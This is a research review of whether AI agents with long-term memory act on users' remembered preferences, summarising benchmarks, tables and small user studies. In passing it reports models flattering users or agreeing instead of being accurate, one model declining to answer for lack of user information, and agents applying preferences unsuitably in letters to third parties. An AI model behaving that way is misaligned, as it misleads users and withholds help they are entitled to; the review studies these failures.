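Behnam and colleagues also had three agent systems read each person's full history, then write a profile of the facts the person had stated and a description of how the person thinks and feels. Models wrote the reference versions and people audited them. All three systems had an F1 score of 0.71 on the descriptions. F1 combines the share of a system's entries that are right with the share of the reference that it found. The systems' typical mistake was to attribute traits to the person that nothing in the conversations supported.

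## Does the agent act on what it remembers?

Suppose Hanna has hay fever and the agent has stored this. In May she asks, "Do I have any allergies?" Her question names the subject, so a search finds the note and the model only has to repeat it. The next day she asks for a good picnic spot. This request doesn't mention her health, but the agent still has to retrieve the note, connect pollen with a meadow in full flower, and give that more weight than the meadow's popularity. An agent can answer the allergy question correctly every time and still recommend the meadow.

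This agent would get full marks on a recall test. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) therefore tested both recall and behaviour on the same preference.

### One preference, two tests

The study uses 20 preferences for each of 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, 1,000 in all. The preferences range from hobbies and tastes to medical conditions and emotional difficulties. Each appears at three strengths, one in each of three otherwise identical versions of the user's history.

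| Strength | How the user reveals hay fever |
|---|---|
| Explicit | She tells the assistant that she gets hay fever every spring |
| Incidental | She asks for help polishing an email that mentions sneezing and suggests a tea house instead of the park |
| Inferential | She describes watery eyes at a spring festival and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy |

The incidental version is almost exactly Hanna's message of 21 March.

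Each history contains about 80 short conversations, totalling about 30,000 tokens, and three-quarters of the conversations are unrelated to the facts being tested. Systems with a memory store processed the conversations one at a time, while models without one read the whole history at once. Each system then received a recall question ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and a practical request (a plan for a spring picnic) in separate sessions, so that neither could reveal the answer to the other. GPT-5 judged the answers. Without the history, the models answered fewer than 3 per cent of the recall questions correctly, so guessing contributes little to the recall scores.

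Four of the 16 systems were models that read the whole history. The other 12 retrieved from a store, using methods ranging from keyword search to Mem0, Letta and Zep, and wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini.

The utilisation rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the agent also acts on:

$$\text{utilisation rate} = \frac{N_{\text{recalled, acted on}}}{N_{\text{recalled, acted on}} + N_{\text{recalled, not acted on}}}$$

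Suppose an agent recalls 15 of a user's 20 preferences and acts on 6 of those 15. Its answers happen to suit 3 of the 5 it couldn't recall. It passes the behaviour test on 9 of 20 preferences, or 45 per cent, but its utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences it acts on, is 6/15, or 40 per cent.

The table gives the results for five systems, as percentages. The last column is the average utilisation rate over the three strengths.

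| System | Recall: explicit | Recall: incidental | Recall: inferential | Use: explicit | Use: incidental | Use: inferential | Use: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 71.9 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
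| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 50.8 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 72.1 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 54.6 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, and on average it acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Nearly every system had the most trouble recalling remarks made in passing. Hints were easier to recall because the whole conversation is about the subject, even though the user never names it.

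Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate from 16.3 to 54.6 per cent. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference comes from its input, which with Mem0 was a few short notes instead of 30,000 tokens of conversation.

On average, agents were least likely to act on the health and emotional preferences they recalled. With Mem0, the agent acted on 45 per cent of the health preferences it recalled and 38 per cent of the emotional ones, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for the other kinds. Feng and colleagues call this a safety problem, and for these memory systems it is. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on health and emotional preferences more often than any other kind, at 71 per cent each. The weakness may come mostly from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers for all twelve memory systems. Claude's trouble with health was in recall, as it remembered only 22 per cent of the conditions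 that users mentioned in passing.

### Where the agent with Mem0 lost the preference

Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it, and reran the practical request with more information in the prompt. They first added the original conversation, which fixed 31 per cent of the cases, evidently those in which Mem0's search had not found the right note. For the rest, they replaced the conversation with one plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", which fixed another 53 per cent of the 722. The remaining 16 per cent failed even with that sentence in the prompt.

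They attribute the 53 per cent to comprehension failures, where the model couldn't infer the preference from the conversation. That fits the email about the tea house, but a third of the cases with explicit preferences also fell into this group, and GPT-4o-mini could surely identify hay fever when the user stated it outright. More likely, it didn't connect an old conversation to a picnic, and a bare statement about the user made the relevance obvious.

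### Why did Zep recall so little?

Zep recalled only 52.9 per cent of the explicit preferences and 2 to 3 per cent of the other preferences. Plain word search over the same conversations recalled 86.7 per cent of the explicit ones.

Zep's design may partly explain why it misses preferences. Its published prompts are written to extract facts that link two different entities, and a feeling such as being out of place at home has no obvious second entity. Zep recalled 30 per cent of emotional preferences and 61 per cent of neutral tastes, while Mem0 recalled more than 90 per cent of both. But Zep still missed about four in ten neutral tastes, even though one such as "I enjoy VR games" splits easily into two entities.

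The configuration probably explains more. Zep keeps every raw message, so a search that included the messages should have done about as well as word search. Feng and colleagues give a version number for Mem0 but neither a version nor search settings for Zep. Zep's other results also vary widely depending on who runs it. It matched Mem0 on HaluMem, and its maker measured 75 per cent on LoCoMo, but Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, measured 41 per cent on LoCoMo. In a test by Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, Zep added an average of only four tokens to each request, and they acknowledge that other settings might improve its results. It is a real problem for a product if several teams fail to set it up well, but that also makes the 52.9 per cent score poor evidence about knowledge graphs.

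### What counts as acting on a preference?

GPT-5 wrote the conversations and both tests, and judged the answers. The judging seems sound. Three human annotators agreed closely with GPT-5 on a sample of 200 verdicts, and so did Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 had information about which answer came from the system with a memory, but when the researchers hid this for 200 verdicts, only ten changed, five in each direction.

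The definition of success is a bigger worry. GPT-5 compared each answer with one the agent's model wrote without any memory, and passed the answer if the preference seemed to have shaped it. If the model already suggested a paved terrace by the sea for a picnic, an agent that remembered Hanna's hay fever could do little to show it. But an agent that recommended the meadow and told her to bring antihistamines might well pass.

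Agents also sometimes pass the behaviour test without recalling the preference. Zep recalled 2.3 per cent of the incidental preferences but passed on 10.8 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole history, passed on about 15 per cent of the incidental preferences it couldn't recall and 12 per cent of those it could. Claude passed on about 35 per cent of those it couldn't recall. Perhaps Claude used details that it failed to report when asked, or perhaps the judge passed answers that suited the user by chance. A utilisation rate of 16 per cent may therefore mean almost no use of memory.

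The generated users make the task simpler than real life. Each preference appears once and never changes, because the researchers removed the later updates and requests to forget that 82 per cent of the chosen preferences originally had. Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider with real users, whose histories are messier. That seems likely for passing remarks, though people also repeat what matters to them. The test also counts the email about sneezing as reliable, so an agent that sensibly declined to record a doubtful remark would fail.

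### How quickly models stop following a stated preference

An earlier test, PrefEval, measured how well models follow a user's preference as the conversation gets longer. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, paired 1,000 preferences with questions whose obvious answer would violate them. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. They inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats between the preference and the question. An answer passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. PrefEval has no questions for which the agent should leave the preference out, and *PairPref* (2026) aims to add them.

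Accuracy started at about 80 per cent and fell below 30 per cent after five exchanges. After ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens, it was below 10 per cent for most models. All the models could read far more than 3,000 tokens, so the preference was still in their input.

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence before the question that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preference but did not restate it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the stronger models on restaurant questions.

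| Model | 10 exchanges | With reminder | 300 exchanges | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

After ten exchanges, Gemini could find and follow the preference but seldom did so without a reminder. After 300, the reminder no longer helped, probably because Gemini could not find the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, still found it after 300 exchanges, but usually only with the reminder.

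Retrieval, which copied the exchanges most similar to the question into the prompt, worked best for most models. Self-criticism, in which the model drafts an answer, checks whether it followed the preference and revises it, was much less reliable. In a multiple-choice version with 84,000 tokens of conversation, one of the Claude 3 models chose correctly 53 per cent of the time unaided, 82 per cent with a reminder, 81 per cent with retrieval and 37 per cent with self-criticism. When a model couldn't find the preference, it tended to invent one in its revision. Reminders had a similar effect in written answers, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user.

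Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on most of the PrefEval topics. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval. A provider would only have to do this training once for all users.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have greatly narrowed the gap between remembering and acting on preferences that a user states outright. In a test by Feng and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 82 per cent of the preferences it recalled from histories of about 27,500 tokens. In PrefEval, most models followed fewer than 10 per cent of preferences at about 3,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues' test is more lenient, but the improvement is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

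Newer models still have trouble with preferences about how they should behave. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three other recent models as personal assistants. When the prompt contained the user's exact preference, the models almost always selected the right setting. But only 60 per cent of their replies then followed the setting for five of the preferences, including brief replies, hidden reasoning and few alternatives, compared with 95 per cent for the other 25. One model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons for the date it had picked. Hanna's wish for short answers is therefore among the hardest for an agent to follow, even though it is easy to remember.

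### Storing the preference as an instruction

If a plain sentence works better than an old conversation, an agent could store preferences as instructions from the start, each with a condition for when it applies. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system does this with corrections people make to agents at work. A language model groups related corrections and writes a rule, such as "check access policies before network settings". It then finds the moment when knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and makes that moment the rule's trigger.

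Rules about format go into the prompt at the start, because a request rarely resembles a format rule, such as one about currency symbols. Between tool calls, the system compares the agent's work so far with the triggers for the other rules and adds any rule that matches. If Hanna wrote only "have a look at this" and attached her lease, the system could add her rule about legal work once the agent had opened the file.

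In 71 scenarios, the agent received corrections while working on one company and then had to apply them while working on another. Running on Claude Opus 4.7, it followed the corrections 10 per cent of the time with no memory, 12 per cent with Mem0, 55 per cent when it retrieved old conversations and 95 per cent with the rules. The version with rules also differs in other ways, including when it shows them, so the experiment can't tell how much of the gain comes from the rules themselves. The same team built the test and the system. Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule did not help on any model and sometimes lowered compliance, apparently because the model weighed the reason and overrode the rule. That may not hold for health, where knowing why Hanna avoids meadows could help an agent steer her away from a hay barn.

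*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used real corrections that one person had made to coding agents over two months. The researchers gave six models 19 new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed a preference. The models complied 32 per cent of the time with no rules, 42.5 per cent with Mem0 and 55 per cent with all the rules in the prompt as plain text. Showing only the relevant rules gave about the same result (54 per cent). The researchers wrote the rules by hand, while Mem0 extracted its own notes, so better notes may explain some of the gain over Mem0. Even with the rules in the prompt, the agents failed to follow the preference in nearly half the checks.

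### Showing a few preferences every time

Searches can miss preferences about style, as the one for Hanna's dinner did. Li and colleagues compared a memory file, which the agent reads in full every time, with three memory systems that use search. With the file, the agent chose the user's preferred way of working in 59 per cent of cases. With any of the search systems it did so in 50 per cent, the same as with no memory. Random choice would score 45 per cent. In a sample of prompts, the file supplied an applicable preference in 60 of 111 cases and the searches in 7 of 334. The searches mostly returned earlier tasks that resembled the new one.

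Chen and Paracha combine search with a short profile that their system rewrites after new sessions and places in every prompt. On PrefEval with ten unrelated exchanges, GPT-4o-mini followed 3 per cent of preferences when it read the whole conversation, 34 per cent with Mem0 and 60.5 per cent with their system. But each PrefEval conversation contains only one relevant preference, so the profile had little else to store. On PERMA, whose users have many preferences, the system completed 73 per cent of the tasks that span several areas of life, compared with 64 per cent when the model read the whole history. On tasks in a single area, the system did slightly worse than plain retrieval.

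A profile can also hold facts that are dangerous to forget, such as a nut allergy. But a preference included in every prompt may affect unrelated answers, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

### Checking the draft

Self-criticism did badly on PrefEval partly because the model had to find the preference again before it could check its answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by preparing a check for each rule beforehand, either a short program for a simple rule or a set of criteria for a language model to apply when the rule needs judgement. The system writes examples that follow the rule, break it or that it doesn't cover, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The system activates the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the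 right result on every example. If it can't produce a reliable check, it keeps the rule as guidance.

While the agent works, the checks can block an action or send a draft back for revision, up to a fixed number of times. A program could count the words in Hanna's answers, but deciding whether a picnic spot would set off her hay fever would require a language model and some information about the place.

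With these checks, compliance in the test on real corrections rose from 54 to 70 per cent. A second experiment used three simulated users and ClawArena, a benchmark of long agent tasks. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences.

| Model | Relevant rules as text | With checks and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8 | 34.7 |
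| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7 | 68.8 |

The agents completed the tasks about equally well either way. Results varied a lot between the three simulated users, by about 16 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with rules as text, but the improvement was similar for all three models. On travel planning, where the rules alone had already cut violations to between 14 and 17 per cent, the checks removed at most another three points. The checks also require extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the methods they compared equal amounts of it.

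## Do users get better help over repeated sessions, and would training for each user do better?

If an agent follows Hanna's preferences, she should reach a good answer sooner and spend less time correcting the agent. Testing this requires a series of conversations in which the user is trying to get something done, so Mehri and colleagues built the MULTISESSIONCOLLAB benchmark. VARS hardly raised the number of tasks solved on it.

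A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulates 100 users, each with a persona and three fixed preferences about how the agent should behave, such as replies of at most three sentences or an outline before the details. Each user brings the agent 20 problems from each of five sets (two of mathematics and one each of logic, general knowledge and medicine). Each session covers one problem, so every agent goes through 10,000 sessions.

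The agent can't see the problem, so it has to ask the user about it. The user keeps a draft answer, also hidden from the agent, and updates it during the conversation. The session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten exchanges. The researchers then mark the draft and count how often the user had to insist on a preference.

| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
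|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, no memory | 41.8 | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| The same with Mem0 | 43.3 | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| The same with session reflections | 46.4 | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, no memory | 36.2 | 2.67 | 14.8 |
| The same with session reflections | 35.2 | 2.62 | 14.7 |
| The same after training to write reflections | 39.6 | 2.01 | 14.0 |

Reflections are notes an agent writes after each session on how to help the user. With them, the larger model solved 4.6 percentage points more of its tasks and needed about one fewer correction per session. Mem0 reduced corrections by three-quarters as much, but increased solved tasks by only a third as much.

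Corrections fell mostly in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. These users have only three preferences, never change them, and state them whenever the agent breaks one, so an agent has little left to discover after five sessions.

### A rule that favours memory

A simulated user in this benchmark learns nothing from a reply that breaks one of her preferences. If she wants three sentences and the agent explains the solution perfectly in four, she leaves her draft unchanged and asks for a shorter version, which uses up one of the ten exchanges, whereas a real person would read the fourth sentence. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the rule isolates the effect of following preferences. The rule also makes memory look more valuable than it would be to Hanna.

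They measured how much the preferences reduced performance by adding the difficulties one at a time. The figures are the larger model's averages over the five problem sets.

| Situation | Tasks solved (%) | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the problem and answers it | 66.7 | – |
| The model helps a user who has no preferences | 62.3 | – |
| The user has preferences and the model has no memory | 41.8 | 2.98 |
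| The model has its own notes from earlier sessions | 46.4 | 1.96 |
| The model has the user's exact preferences from the start | 46.3 | 1.61 |

The model scored about 20 points lower when users had preferences, and memory recovered less than a quarter of that loss. Giving the model the exact preferences recovered no more, so most of the loss doesn't come from a lack of information about them. Users still had to correct the agent that had this information 1.6 times per session, which suggests that it had trouble following the preferences. Some preferences probably also make a problem harder to explain, as a limit of three sentences would for a long proof.

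Mehri and colleagues had expected the exact preferences to set an upper limit on performance. The notes did better than the exact preferences on only one problem set, the harder mathematics, and slightly worse on the other four. The researchers suggest that the notes did about as well because they are more detailed than the preferences.

The 7-billion-parameter model probably did worse with its untrained notes because they captured little. Users corrected it almost as often as before, and the notes took up room in its instructions. After training, its success rate was 3.4 points higher than with no memory. The training and test users were different, but their preferences probably came from the same list of about twenty, so the model may partly have learned what kinds of preference to look for. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.5 points from untrained notes. VARS ran on a model of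 that size, which may be one reason its gain was so small.

Giving the model the full history of past sessions worked less well than giving it notes. After 20 sessions, the history was about 21,700 tokens long and the notes were 216. On the medical questions, the larger model solved 45.8 per cent of tasks with no memory, 44.1 per cent with the full history and 50.0 per cent with notes. With the full history, its output often stopped making sense, a problem that newer models with longer context windows would probably avoid.

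### Nineteen people, ninety minutes

Mehri and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 19 university volunteers, all with a background in computing or electrical engineering. Each volunteer completed four series of three sessions. Two series involved only coding, and two mixed writing, mathematics and coding. Only one series in each pair used an agent with memory. The researchers assigned the preferences and told participants to insist on them, though participants could add their own.

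| Series | Turns, first session | Turns, third session | Satisfaction, first session | Satisfaction, third session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Coding, without | 8 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mixed, with memory | 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Mixed, without | 8 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

Turns are medians, and satisfaction is an average on a five-point scale. By the third session, people with the memory agent finished in four fewer turns in both kinds of series. But in the first coding session, before the agent had anything to remember, conversations with it were already 1.7 turns shorter on average, compared with 3.8 turns in the third. For the mixed tasks, the gaps were 1.0 turns in the first session and 2.4 in the third. First-session gaps of this size are unsurprising with 19 people, but they suggest the benefit of memory is probably nearer two turns than four.

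Satisfaction diverged between the two groups mostly because it fell among people whose agent had no memory. People who had to repeat the same instructions three times within minutes became annoyed, while those with the memory agent ended only a little happier than they started. The twelve sessions and their surveys took about an hour and a half in total, so the study can't show whether an agent still saves its user effort after a month.

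The scale for following preferences also favours agents with memory, because its top two ratings are for following preferences without a reminder, which an agent with no memory can hardly do. Some participants said that the agent felt less personal in the mixed series, but their ratings in the third session were higher there than for coding. The mixed series used only general preferences, such as starting with a plan, which carry over easily from an essay to a program. Participants found that restating a preference still worked better than relying on the agent's memory of it.

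### Agents that book and order

Ordering Hanna's dinner is harder than answering a question well, because a wrong order costs money. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 66 tools and tests them on food delivery, visits to shops and restaurants, and travel bookings. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, and each makes at least ten requests in sequence.

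Between requests the agent sees new conversations and logs of what the user browsed, bought and reviewed. Some of this reveals a preference, some shows that a preference has appeared, changed or lapsed, and some is irrelevant. The agent either rereads the whole history, writes and revises its own memory, or retrieves similar stored records. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed over four attempts.

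| Model | Whole history | Memory the model writes | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 23.1 | 20.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse when they rely on memory. Their scores support this for retrieval, but about half of the models improved with a memory they wrote themselves. The six strongest models all did worse with a self-written memory, while many of the weaker ones improved. A strong model can find what it needs in a long history, so a summary can only remove information. A weak model has less to read when it uses a summary. The comparison includes no agent without any history, so it can't show how much either kind of memory helps compared with having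 none.

In VitaBench, scores generally fell over a user's successive requests, whether the agent had a memory or the whole history. This is the opposite of the trend in MULTISESSIONCOLLAB. A VitaBench user has about 36 preferences, some of which change, and the relevant evidence gets harder to find as the logs grow.

The models were also inconsistent, with Claude Opus 4.6 completing only 34 per cent of tasks on all four attempts. Even when given the user's true preferences, the Claude and DeepSeek models completed only 51 and 53 per cent of tasks respectively. The models often picked a popular or highly rated item over the one that suited the user.

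The hardest tasks depend on something the agent doesn't yet know. Suppose Hanna wants groceries delivered only on days when she works from home. The agent has to remember that condition, notice that it doesn't know whether she will be working from home on Thursday, and ask. The Claude models averaged 46 per cent on ordinary requests and 27 per cent on requests like this one.

### Would training on each user's data do better?

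If a model still leaves half the tasks undone when the prompt states the user's true preferences, training might teach it what a description can't. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this with real people. In 2023, the PRISM project collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries, about 45 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

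The first model was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together, to make the replies people preferred more likely and the ones they passed over less likely. The third had the same training, plus ten soft-prompt vectors for each person, blended from a shared set in proportions fitted to that person's ratings during training. The fourth was a Llama model with a written profile in its prompt, containing either the person's demographic details alone or those details with a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations.

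| Model | First choice after one reply (%) | Rating, compared with the ordinary model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, with personal vectors | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0 | – | – |
| Written profile in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ratings ran from 0 to 100, and the prices were hypothetical. Training on the whole group produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings, and the personal vectors added only 1.5 points. When people ranked the models after a longer conversation, the rankings of the two trained models did not differ significantly. Training on the whole group also produced about three-quarters of LatentPersonal's gain over its base model.

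People liked the model with a written profile less than the one with no personalisation, though much of the difference was due to length. The model with a profile wrote the shortest opening replies, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the trained ones, and every extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by more than half. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the profile's disadvantage in the rankings was no longer significant. Replies averaged 59 points with the fuller summary, about level with the ordinary model, but 52 with demographic details alone, because age, gender and job gave the model little information about what people wanted to read.

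Kirk and colleagues caution that this result came from small open models and untuned prompts, and they expect written profiles to work better on the strongest commercial models. The summaries also came from one round of conversations two years earlier, so the test is weak evidence about a memory that grows with use. The age of the data probably mattered less, because 92 per cent of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences in 2023 still held. The trained models were also more flattering, and people rewarded them for it, so part of their lead may not reflect better help.

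Written records do better in other comparisons. *LaMP* is a set of seven tasks in classifying or writing text for a particular person. The best retrieval method in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) beat a model without personalisation by 15.3 per cent on average across the set. Direct comparisons with training are rarer. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) cites two, including one by Salemi and Zamani. The LatentPersonal tests are closer to Hanna's situation. In those tests, training beat plain text with one example from the user but not with sixteen.

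Training seems to help most when the agent has almost no information about the user and can draw on other people's preferences. The evidence so far suggests that further training for each user adds little, and after a few months Hanna would have given the agent plenty of text to work from.

### How far can simulated users stand in for people?

MULTISESSIONCOLLAB and VitaBench both use language models to play the users. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play every participant in their study, based on the person's demographics and self-described values. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did.

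Simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models, it agreed with the real person about which of the four was best 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it read the person's actual conversations, agreement rose to 40 per cent. People's own ratings and rankings agreed 69 per cent of the time. A personalisation method could therefore suit the average user but not a particular person, and simulated users would probably miss the problem.

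The simulated users also behaved differently from people. In their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 45 per cent of the time and the one in the last position best 7 per cent of the time, while people only slightly favoured the last position. They wrote polished paragraphs where people wrote fragments, kept to stock topics such as remote work, and agreed with the assistant far more readily.

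Agreeable simulated users can make an agent look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same tool-based tasks, and the agents succeeded more often with the simulators. The simulators gave uniformly positive feedback, while people complained when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for a shop. The simulators made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well.

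The VitaBench scores may therefore be too high, since GPT-4.1 both played the users and judged the results. In MULTISESSIONCOLLAB the bias is harder to predict. The researchers instructed its simulated users to be stricter than people, which inflates the measured benefit of memory more than the agent's overall score. The simulator also couldn't play users reliably in coding tasks, so Mehri and colleagues had to leave those out.

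### Evidence from longer use

Few published studies follow real people who use an agent with memory for more than a day, and most are very small. The four-month MemUse trial is the main exception. In the pilot for *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025), seven people agreed to use an agent for five days, and three stopped after the first day. Participants described the agent as increasingly personal, but people who know that a system is learning about them may well expect it to seem more personal. *LOOM* (2025), which builds a graph of what a learner knows and uses it to suggest lessons, had ten users for two days, all colleagues or professional contacts.

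A longer study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), followed users for 14 days as they used an emotional-support companion with memory. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, and people needed to write less each day. The memory is a plausible explanation for these changes.

In a much larger trial at Google DeepMind, personalisation did not make a chatbot seem more useful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analysed the 992 who completed five daily conversations about their relationships. One chatbot remembered nothing, another received a summary of the earlier conversations, and the third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. People rated the two personalised chatbots as knowing them much better. But ratings of usefulness and competence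 rose over the five days by about the same amount in all three groups. Without a control group, that increase would have looked like a benefit of memory.

The trial was not a demanding test of memory, though, because the researchers set a new topic every day. A summary of Monday's talk about boundaries may have had little bearing on Tuesday's talk about repairing a friendship. Someone who asks for help with similar contracts every week has more to gain from memory. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, even though the memory group's chatbot had no earlier session to draw on. They suspect that the instructions telling the chatbot how to personalise caused this, which would mean that a prompt's wording can have an effect before any record of the user exists.

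LinkedIn's hiring assistant, which helps recruiters find candidates, uses a long-term memory in production. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Long-Term Semantic Memory for LinkedIn's Hiring Agent*, report that this memory, a tree of summaries, improved the correctness of answers by more than 5 per cent and a combined measure of retrieval accuracy by more than 10 per cent. These figures don't show whether recruiters filled jobs faster or liked the assistant better.

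A later LinkedIn experiment measured effort, but with simulated recruiters. In *Procedure Inference as Memory*, Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 30 recruiters with five hiring projects each. Each recruiter has some strict requirements and some flexible ones, and the assistant must infer which are which from the candidates the recruiter accepts and rejects. During the first five days, a model writes rules for interpreting these decisions. For example, if a recruiter at first rejects candidates only for their location but later accepts some who live elsewhere, the model might conclude that location is flexible. The assistant then applies the rules for nine more days.

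With these rules, conversations took up to 39 per cent fewer turns than with no memory. But the recruiters follow fixed rules, which makes them much easier to learn than people. The assistant was still unreliable on the hardest test, where it had to identify which requirement a recruiter had relaxed after a candidate turned down an approach, or say that there was too little evidence to tell. The best version got 60 per cent right on both kinds of case, with about ten cases of each.

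Praveen Bodigutla says in Stack Overflow's *Inside LinkedIn's cognitive memory agent for agentic personalization* (2026) that LinkedIn also treats the number of turns as a sign of friction in its real product. The company could therefore run the same comparison with working recruiters by switching the memory off for some of them.

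## When does remembering the user make answers worse?

The record that saves Hanna from repeating herself can also make the assistant's reply worse than if it knew nothing about her. This can happen in at least four ways. The remark about honey, a remedy with little good evidence for it, is an addition to her six messages.

| Harm | What the agent has stored | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A preference applied where it doesn't belong | Hanna wants short answers | Drafts two lines to her landlord's lawyer and leaves out the dates |
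| An old preference treated as current | Hanna is vegetarian | Leaves every fish restaurant off the list in October |
| Agreement in place of accuracy | Hanna once wrote that local honey cures hay fever | Tells her that honey works when she asks whether it does |
| A person reduced to a stereotype | Hanna comes from Leeds | Sends her to British pubs in Lisbon |

### Jokes in a letter to the bank

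*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests the first harm on messages to third parties. Each of ten invented users has a memory of about 152 items. Five of these are preferences about how the assistant should write: a role, a style, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. The model writes to 39 recipients on the user's behalf, for example to a tax official about a discrepancy. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences were suitable.

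The table shows the percentages of unsuitable and suitable preferences that appeared in the messages. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to apply the preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest.

| Model | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 12.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 | 84.8 |
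| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0 | 87.9 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 21.5 | 86.6 |

One reply described a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company in the voice of a comedian, and another introduced the user to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Every model could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting did not cause these replies.

The four models in the table applied suitable preferences equally often but differed by 45 points on unsuitable ones. They don't fit Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models turn all preferences up or down together, which is based on the finding that models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. The conclusion does fit the weakest model, Mistral 7B, which applied 50 per cent of the suitable preferences and 38 per cent of the unsuitable ones. The instruction reduced Gemini's misapplication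 by 74 points and its use of suitable preferences by only four, so much of the problem looks like a bad default. The remaining errors are still serious for an agent that sends letters without showing them to the user first, and real cases will be less clear-cut than those on which three people agree.

Reasoning before answering raised both rates in two model families. When the prompt contained the instruction, though, the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary version on both.

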